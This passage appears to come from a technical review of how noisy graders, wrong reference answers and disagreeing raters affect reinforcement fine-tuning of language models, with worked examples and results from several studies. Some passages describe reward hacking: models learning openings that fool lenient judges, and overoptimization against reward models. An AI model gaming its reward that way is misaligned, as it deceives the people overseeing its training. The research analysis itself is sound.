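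The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It sets the weight with which each answer changes the model:

- weight of an accepted answer = false negative rate
- weight of a rejected answer = false negative rate − 1

In the example, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A good answer averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a bad answer averages 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6. On average, training therefore makes bad answers less likely without directly changing the probability of good ones. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, good answers become more common.

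Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training using a method they call appeals. A rule-based checker graded every answer to a set of maths problems. TinyV, a small language model trained to check answers, then rechecked a random 10% of the rejections.

Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 624. TinyV rechecks about a tenth of the rejections, or 62, and overturns 10, which suggests about 100 wrong rejections in all. The estimated false negative rate is 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. Cai and colleagues smoothed this figure over time by giving each new estimate a weight of 10% and the previous average a weight of 90%.

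The method assumes that the checker never accepts a bad answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection. Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers to maths problems and wrongly accepted none. One of the 52 was 0.028672, which equals the stored answer, 448/15625. A language model verifier wrongly accepted 168 of the 500. If TinyV is similarly lenient, some of the rejections it overturned were correct, and the estimated false negative rate is too high.

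### Why GRPO cancels these corrections

Adding either correction to standard GRPO doesn't change the training, because both only shift and rescale the reward, and GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. When a grader accepts three of eight answers, the uncorrected advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, as before. With the backward correction, the rewards are 1.17 and −0.50, their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is 0.807. The advantage of an accepted answer is still (1.17 − 0.125) / 0.807 = +1.29.

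Cai and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they don't subtract the group mean either.

El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward formula but keep a form of the division. They estimate what the variance of the rewards would have been with a perfect grader, and use that estimate in place of the observed spread. In one test, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1:

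| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 78.38% |
| Random errors, no correction | 75.73% |
| Correction with the usual division | 75.44% |
| Correction with the estimated variance | 77.88% |

As the algebra predicts, correcting the rewards and then dividing as usual made almost no difference. The estimated variance recovered most of the loss.

The formula is awkward to use with small groups, though. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.1, if the grader accepts two of eight answers, the formula gives a variance slightly below zero, so the code needs to set a minimum variance. The published algorithm also divides by the variance, while GRPO divides by its square root. Implementers should check which one their code uses.

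### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues compared several ways of grading on real checker errors. Their results, averaged over six maths tests, show the percentage of problems solved per attempt:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
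| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction with appeals beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the checker instead of the language model judge made a bigger difference, 11.5 points for the largest model. Training with the judge left Llama worse than it started. The judge's false positives are a plausible cause, since the rule-based checker rarely produces them.

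It is less clear why the correction helped. Under Cai and colleagues' assumptions, the uncorrected reward already pushes the model in the right direction on average, and the backward correction makes that push larger. The forward weights are the original rewards minus a constant (0.9 in the example), and subtracting the same constant from every answer's reward doesn't change the average direction of training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but argue that the constant still matters in practice because of small samples, clipping and the drift penalty. Some of the gain may also come from no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation.

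El Mansouri and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. When all questions share the same error rates, their correction in Dr. GRPO amounts to dividing every advantage by J. For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, this doubled the advantages and raised accuracy from 53.0% to 68.5%.

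A perfect grader gave only 65.7% in that experiment. The correction can at best restore the perfect grader's signal on average, so the extra 2.8 points must come from something else. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. The gain could also be due to chance, since they report single figures without error bars.

Before estimating error rates, a team could try the simpler changes this result points to. It could drop the division by the standard deviation, then try larger advantages or a weaker drift penalty. If those changes bring the same improvement, the team doesn't need the correction.

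El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the correction on existing reward models, counting a positive score as acceptance. It improved results in every comparison they ran with Dr. GRPO, by 2.3 to 6.7 points in maths and 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming.

Results with those reward models also show that a higher J doesn't always lead to better training. AceMath-7B-RM had a false positive rate of 0.02 and a false negative rate of 0.39, so its J was about 0.59. The other maths reward model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had a J of about 0.46. Without correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% when trained with AceMath, compared with 64.0% with the other model.

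The measured error rates may not have applied during training, because El Mansouri and colleagues made their bad answers by corrupting correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The reward models' errors also probably weren't random. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A model can learn to write that opening, and correcting for an average error rate won't prevent this.

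Cai and colleagues did test errors that depend on an answer's format. They kept the false positive rate at 0.2 and set the false negative rate at 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, although Rad and colleagues' theory predicts improvement whenever J is above 0. Training with the backward correction raised accuracy to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. These gains are encouraging, but a change that only rescales or shifts the reward shouldn't make that much difference, so the uncorrected run may have been unstable for some other reason.

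### If the error rates are wrong

Misestimating the grader's error rates mainly changes the size of the backward correction. If J is really 0.6 but the team estimates it as 0.2, the corrected push is three times too large, and random errors in the rewards grow by the same factor. If the two estimated rates add up to more than 1, the denominator becomes negative and training favours the answers the grader rejects. Cai and colleagues' code prevents this by keeping the denominator above a small positive number.

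They also trained with deliberately wrong estimates, using true rates of 0.1 for false positives and 0.2 for false negatives. The backward correction did well when they underestimated the error rates and worse when they overestimated them, so a team unsure of its rates should use the lower estimate. The forward correction's results hardly changed when they varied the estimated false negative rate between 0.1 and 0.3, which makes it the safer choice when estimates are rough.

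If the team uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, neither correction can fix a question on which the grader scores bad answers higher than good ones. The backward correction strengthens the push toward bad answers, and the forward correction leaves the push's average direction unchanged. The team would have to find those questions individually. Corrections of this kind have also failed in tests on real errors in reference answers.

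## What wrong reference answers do to training

A wrong reference answer causes the same grading mistake every time its question comes up. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the dataset lists 14. The grader then gives every 12 a score of 0 and every 14 a score of 1. If the grader's mistakes were random, it would reject a correct answer on some attempts and accept it on others, so the errors would partly cancel.

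When a question's reference answer is wrong, the true positive rate for that question is 0, because no correct answer can match the reference. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that match it. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is therefore negative, or zero if no answer matches.

### A dataset that is 90% right

Suppose grading is perfect on 90% of the questions, and the other 10% have wrong references that 30% of wrong answers match. J is 1 on the first set and −0.3 on the second, so the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.87. The grader favours a wrong answer over the right one on a tenth of the questions, even though its average J looks excellent.

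Suppose the model writes eight answers to one of those questions. Four are correct, and only one of the wrong answers matches the reference. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven, including all four correct answers, get −0.38 each. If none had matched, all eight advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The damage depends on how much of what the model learns on one question carries over to others. If a tenth of the references are wrong and the model gets every question right half the time, the advantage gap between right and wrong answers is 2.0 where the reference is correct and −0.84 where it is wrong. A model that learned only general habits, such as checking its arithmetic, would respond to the average gap, 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.84 = 1.72, and improve about 86% as fast as it would with correct references. A model that learned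 each question separately would learn the wrong answer to a tenth of them. Real models do some of both, which helps explain why experiments with wrong references have produced such different results.

### Large gains from bad rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on several kinds of deliberately poor reward. (The first author, Rulin Shao, isn't the Shao who introduced GRPO.) To get wrong references, they took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept the questions where that answer was marked wrong. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. After 300 steps of GRPO, it had gained:

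| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. They picked questions at random and flipped the reward for every answer to them, so right answers scored 0 and wrong ones 1. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, the model peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with no flips. Training collapsed when they flipped rewards on 50% of questions.

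The theory of random errors predicts this pattern, even though Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, instead of GRPO. Average J is 1 minus twice the flip rate, which is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. Unlike wrong references, their flips gave the model little chance to learn a specific mistake. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer instead of one in particular. Few questions, if any, came up twice, because the 150 plotted steps used at most 128 questions each, or about 19,000 of the 57,000 available.

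In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model reached 70.21% before its answers grew long enough to hit the length limit. Lv and colleagues concluded that training mostly brings out reasoning the model learned earlier.

### Where the gains came from

Rulin Shao's team found one such habit in the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and then predicted the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points to the model's overall score. Without any training, a prompt that made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, to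 64.4%.

Random rewards don't favour code, so Rulin Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the gain in the algorithm and attributed it to clipping. Suppose clipping takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching that limit, while a token at 10% reaches it at 12%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Without clipping, the steady gain disappeared, and runs improved or got worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes training with clipping and random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are.

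Low starting scores also made the gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the untrained model can get with ordinary prompting. Lv and colleagues reported a starting score of 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Rulin Shao's team measured 41.6% for the same model on the same test. Much of the rise from 5% to 72% probably came from the model learning to put its answer where the grader checks for it.

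Some of the gains may also come from test answers the model had already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues this, but it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had only learned the answer format would show the same pattern. The 2025 AIME competition is better evidence because its questions are newer than the model. Format, wrong and random rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, compared with about +10 on the 2024 competition. Correct references kept a clear advantage. These figures are rough, since each competition has only 30 questions.

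The gains rarely appeared outside the Qwen family. On Llama and OLMo models, wrong and random rewards mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Rulin Shao and colleagues wrote that the gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Checking whether the wrong answers were wrong

None of this fully explained the 24.1-point gain from wrong references. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang reported that many of those references were right. They checked 20 by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

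Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge looked for reference answers that were supposed to be wrong but matched a valid answer. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judge's decisions, improved its prompt, and found no errors in a fresh 100. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 questions.

The true share of correct references may have been higher than 16.4%. At that share, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct references only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unrepresentative by chance, or some correct references remained after the cleaning. In the second case, the experiment understates the harm from wrong references.

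Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and no drift penalty. The model trained on all-wrong references scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition, than the model trained on correct references. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the box, and scored up to 5.6 points lower. Given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points.

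They conclude that the earlier findings are invalid, which is partly right. The gap between correct and wrong references on MATH-500 was 5 points in *Spurious Rewards* and 9 after cleaning. Correct references in the "wrong" set could explain some of the increase, although the two teams' training set-ups weren't identical. But all-wrong references still gave roughly the same result as a format reward, so the observation that Qwen models can gain something from them still partly holds, though the claim that label quality hardly matters does not.

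Smaller shares of wrong references also lowered accuracy. The drop grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. A 1.5-point drop is only seven or eight questions on MATH-500 and could be chance, but accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong references rose, and that trend is less likely to be chance.

Random references did the most damage. With a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the reference, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, even though Zhu and Kang stopped this run early. This is odd because a model should rarely produce the random number, so most groups should have no effect. One possible explanation is that training strongly reinforced a few lucky guesses, since a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

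### Changing the algorithm didn't help

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified algorithms with half the references wrong. Two of them were Dr. GRPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rate. The other three work as follows:

- TIS corrects for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.
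- DAPO loosens clipping in one direction and skips groups in which every answer has the same reward.
- SAPO adapts the clipping to each answer's advantage.

None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with correct references.

The forward correction was unlikely to work, because it doesn't change the average direction of training on a question whose reference is wrong. DAPO skips uniform groups, which could even backfire. When no answer matches a wrong reference, the group is uniform, so DAPO discards these harmless errors and keeps the ones that train the model toward wrong answers.

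### Errors made by people

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used mistakes that people had made in ordinary work. They drew 600 training items at random from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning plain-English questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled the two cases where they disagreed. They found and corrected errors in 372 of the 600, or 62%.

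They then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original items and on the corrected ones. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the reference query. They tested the models on a version of BIRD in which another group had corrected 161 of 498 items. Models trained on the original data were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the corrected data. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either, and one model did significantly worse with it than with ordinary GRPO.

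This is the most useful result for a team with its own labels, because the errors were real and the comparison covered several model families. A few hundred careful corrections helped more than any of the modified algorithms. The result still needs independent replication. Bridgewater AIA Labs, where Kang also works, sponsored the study. The lab's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* summarizes the same work, so it doesn't count as separate confirmation.

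### Warning signs during a run

Training on all-wrong references looked healthy by the most obvious measure. The average reward was 149% higher than with correct references, or about two and a half times as high. The wrong references had come from the model's own favourite answers, so they were easy to match. Other measures were more worrying:

- Entropy was 9% lower on average, meaning that the model settled on its answers sooner.
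- Answers were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter across the runs with wrong references. On AIME, they fell from 1,343 tokens with correct references to 932 with all-wrong ones.
- Average test accuracy peaked at around step 200 and then fell, while the model with correct references improved until about step 600.

High reward isn't always a sign of wrong references, though. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with the model's most common wrong answer, and the reward usually fell as the share of wrong references rose. They used only questions that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the right answer was often more common than the wrong one, and a wrong reference made the reward harder to get. When they trained a Llama model on mathematics, the reward curve was almost the same however many references were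 wrong.

Length and entropy are ambiguous too, because a model that has learned to solve the task efficiently can also give shorter, more uniform answers. The safest check is to test the model on a small set of questions with independently verified answers. If the training reward keeps rising while accuracy on that set stalls or falls, the team should stop the run and inspect the references.

### Which models generalise and which memorise

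Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with up to 90% of the reference answers wrong. With up to 30% wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean data. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got noticeably worse once 50% of the answers were wrong.

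To find out why, they trained models on just eight mathematics questions with correct answers. They recorded when the reward came within 1% of its maximum and how much the model had improved on MATH-500 by then:

| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama reached high rewards fastest but generalised least to new problems. When a language model judged Llama's reasoning, many of the correct answers came after steps that didn't support them, which suggests that Llama had memorised the answers. Its outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so variety alone doesn't protect a model from memorising. The ability to reach an answer by several sensible routes matters more.

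Rahman and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B more tolerant of wrong reference answers by first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. After both steps, reinforcement fine-tuning improved the model even with 70% of the references wrong. After fine-tuning on the worked solutions alone, it brought no meaningful gain at that error rate. Few teams have the resources to train on 52 billion extra tokens, so it is more practical to start from a model that is already strong in the subject.

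Wrong references seem to do less harm in these results than in Zhu and Kang's, but the two studies used different errors. Zhu and Kang's wrong references were answers the model was already more likely to give than the right one. Rahman and colleagues used questions the model could sometimes solve, and on many of them it was probably more likely to give the right answer from the start.

### Wrong answers the model can and can't reach

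*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong references into active ones, which the model sometimes gives as answers, and inactive ones, which it never gives. Training can reinforce an active wrong reference, while an inactive one wastes the question but doesn't teach a mistake.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of error. For inactive errors, they used text that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced. This is harsher than an ordinary dataset because the model can always produce the wrong reference answer. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%. The refinement columns show the effect of Yang and colleagues' repair, online label refinement.

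| Wrong references | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% active errors, ordinary GRPO left the model worse than it started, but with 90% inactive errors, the model still gained more than 11 points from the 80 questions with correct references.

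Refinement relies on a pattern that Yang and colleagues saw during training. Early on, the model gave more right answers even to questions with wrong references, because what it learned on the other questions carried over. Later, its accuracy on questions with wrong references fell behind its accuracy on the rest. The method tries to find the right answers before that happens.

On each pass through the data, the method records the model's most common answer to a question and the share of attempts that gave it. After about five passes, the latest most common answer replaces the reference if the recorded share has been rising and that answer has been the most common on more passes than any other. For example, suppose the most common answer accounts for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 of eight attempts on successive passes. A line fitted to those shares rises by 8.75 percentage points per pass, which is above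 the 5-point threshold that worked best in the paper's tests. If the most common answer was 12 on four of the five passes, including the latest, 12 becomes the new reference.

When half the references were wrong and active, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct. Dropping either condition made the replacements noticeably less accurate. The best method that ignored the original references and trained only on the model's own answers averaged 36.9%, compared with 41.9% for refinement with active errors and 44.9% with inactive ones.

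Across all five error rates, refinement added an average of 3.6 points with inactive errors and 3.9 with active ones. These results are promising but come from one team and mostly from a small dataset, though a run with 4,000 problems also showed gains. If the model's most common answer is wrong, refinement can replace a correct reference with a wrong one. It could also do little for Zhu and Kang's all-wrong set, where the stored references were already the model's most common answers.

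### How this fits the theory of random errors

Applied to each question separately, the theory from Rad and colleagues fits both kinds of wrong reference, since J is 0 for an inactive error and below 0 for an active one. It doesn't cover how learning on one question affects another, which Yang and colleagues add. In their analysis, right answers tend to win early in training as long as the share of wrong references stays below

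critical share = γ × C / (γ × C + N)

C is the average strength of the push on questions with correct references, N is the average strength on questions with wrong references, and γ measures how much learning carries over between questions. The result also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference answer.

If we use 2.0 and 0.84 from the earlier example as rough values for C and N, the critical share is 70% when learning carries over fully (γ = 1). A model that memorises has a low γ, and at γ = 0.3 the critical share is 42%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured γ for a typical project, but they show how one model could tolerate far more wrong references than another.

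The theory also treats answers only as right or wrong, but every difference between answers affects training. An answer that matches a wrong reference has still finished within the length limit and put its result in the box. Rewarding it teaches the model to do both, which is probably why training with all-wrong references could work as well as training with a format reward instead of ruining the model.

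### Outside mathematics and code

All the experiments with wrong references used tasks in mathematics, science, puzzles or database queries, where software can compare an answer with a stored one. Zhu and Kang say that open-ended tasks still need testing.

The closest evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained a model on general requests for help, using reward models that picked the better of two answers 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to 200 requests. Training with the 85% reward model gave only a 4-point net advantage over training with the 75% one, but the 65% one led to much worse results. The experiment varied how well the reward models had learned people's preferences, but didn't test what happens when the labels themselves are wrong.

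Wrong labels should do more harm in a task with only two labels, such as content moderation. When the reference is wrong, every wrong answer matches it, so every error is active and J on that question is −1. If 10% of the labels are wrong, average J is 0.8 instead of 0.87, and even with full carry-over, the critical share is 50% instead of 70%.

The second reason is probably more important. The wrong answers to two mathematics problems usually have little in common, so a model can't learn a general rule from them. But human labelling errors often share a cause. If reviewers don't recognise a slur, they will mislabel every post that contains it, and the model can learn to treat the slur as harmless as easily as it would learn a correct rule. Correct labels on other posts won't do much to counter this.

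A team can measure the effect on its own task by copying the BIRD experiment. The team would correct a few hundred training items, train the same model on the original and corrected versions in separate runs, with more than one run for each version, and compare the results on test items that someone has checked separately.

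## When people disagree about what is good

Correcting labels works when a question has a right answer, but when competent people want different answers, the team has to decide how to combine their judgements. Teams that train a reward model on comparisons often make this decision unknowingly by using the standard formula.

### How comparisons become a reward

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard formula for turning the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. It assumes that all raters share the same scores and that their choices differ only by chance. It also assumes a consistent order, so if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which compares preference-learning methods, points out that real preferences break both assumptions. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to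 A when a different quality decides each comparison.

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the brief answer. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the brief answer 60% of the time. One score per answer can't distinguish these cases, although in the first case 40% of users dislike every answer they get.

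Training then exaggerates the majority's taste. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use a standard result for the best trade-off between reward and the drift penalty:

new share of an answer ∝ original share × e^(t × reward)

The strength of optimization, t, rises as the penalty gets weaker. If the model starts with equal shares of brief and detailed answers, 60% are brief at t = 1, 88% at t = 5 and 98% at t = 10. GRPO strengthens this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes a reward gap of 0.41 count as much as a gap of 4.

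### An election nobody announced

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters want different things, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule adds up each answer's share of the vote against every rival.

Take three answers to one question. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score |
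|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda score, so B gets the highest reward. This happens because the best-fitting scores have to reproduce each answer's total wins, even if they predict the wrong winner in a single contest. Fitting the formula to these votes puts B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A.

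The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the team had compared only A and B, A would have won. Adding weak answers to the comparisons can therefore change which answer training favours.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real reward model sees few comparisons per question and fills in the rest by generalising, so its rankings tend towards Borda count but may not match it exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions another limit of the analogy. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write endless answers, and those answers change as the team collects more data.

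B may even be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. But the team never chose this rule, and raters can exploit it. If the 60% who favour A pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's score drops to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for it. Say 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. Showing it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but only 20% of users would prefer to see it, so training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to leave it out. They proved that no method can always recover the average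 benefit from comparisons alone, however many the team collects. They also warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

The ranking matches the average benefit when opinions vary in the same way for every answer, so a team should worry most about answers that divide people much more than other answers do.

One alternative is Nash learning, which treats training as a two-player game and aims for a model whose answers would win at least half the votes against any other model's. In the example, it would choose A, even though 40% of the raters like that answer least. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) compares the methods by the ratio of the best possible average user satisfaction to the average each method achieves. In the worst case, this ratio is at least about twice as high for RLHF as for Nash learning, and RLHF's can be far higher when training limits drift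 from the starting model.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the split pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair:

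| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. Even so, errors explain a minority of the disagreements. Most of the rest are about things the request didn't specify, such as length, format and technical level, rather than deep moral conflicts. A team can often settle these by stating its house style or letting users choose.

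Disagreement on sensitive subjects is harder to settle. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters scored the answers on a five-point scale and disagreed on 85% of them. In a statistical model, men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's, and conservatives' ratings for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals'. But people also disagreed a lot within each group, where Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. A rater's gender or politics therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

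Reward models handle disagreement between raters badly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged scores. The average difference between the rewards it gave two answers was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better answer, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The model therefore gave almost as much extra reward for satisfying one side as for satisfying everyone.

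A language model used as a judge did no better. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 74% of those on which they split. On split pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. It also gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear question, but 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. Training on these scores would discourage a model from asking clarifying questions, even if the team wants it to ask them.

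### Is disagreement noise or information?

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues against the usual practice of taking a majority vote and treating the other raters as mistaken. If three of five people call a message rude, the accurate description is "60% find it rude", and the label "rude" omits part of that. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people separate hate speech from merely offensive posts, suggests that majority labels make models overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. Its evidence covers one dataset and one model family, so it presents this as a hypothesis for other kinds of data.

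The same study notes that a two-to-one vote may only mean that one rater misread the post. This could happen often. If everyone would agree on a post after careful reading, but each rater misreads it 10% of the time, three raters will split on 27% of such posts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some raters have no preference until they have to give one on the form. If so, preserving their answers would add noise to the data.

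Some disagreement reflects real differences of opinion and some is noise, and asking the same raters again helps to tell them apart. A rater who gives the same minority judgement a few weeks later probably means it, while one who switches back and forth was probably guessing.

Some evidence suggests that keeping raters' disagreements in the data improves training. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models with DPO on every individual rating and found a 53% larger reduction in toxicity than with majority votes. But their 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 different answers, so using majority votes left about a third as much training data, which may explain part of the difference. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model serves each group's wishes.

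### When the reward rises and quality falls

Even if the team combines its raters' judgements well, the reward model only approximates them. If training optimizes the reward hard enough, the model learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly, and people like the answers less even as the reward keeps rising. This is overoptimization, a form of reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave it its best-known measurements. Asking people to judge the model at every stage would have taken too many labels, so they let a "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized answers against those, and checked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

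gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and is back to 0 at 55. Methods such as DPO aren't immune, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them.

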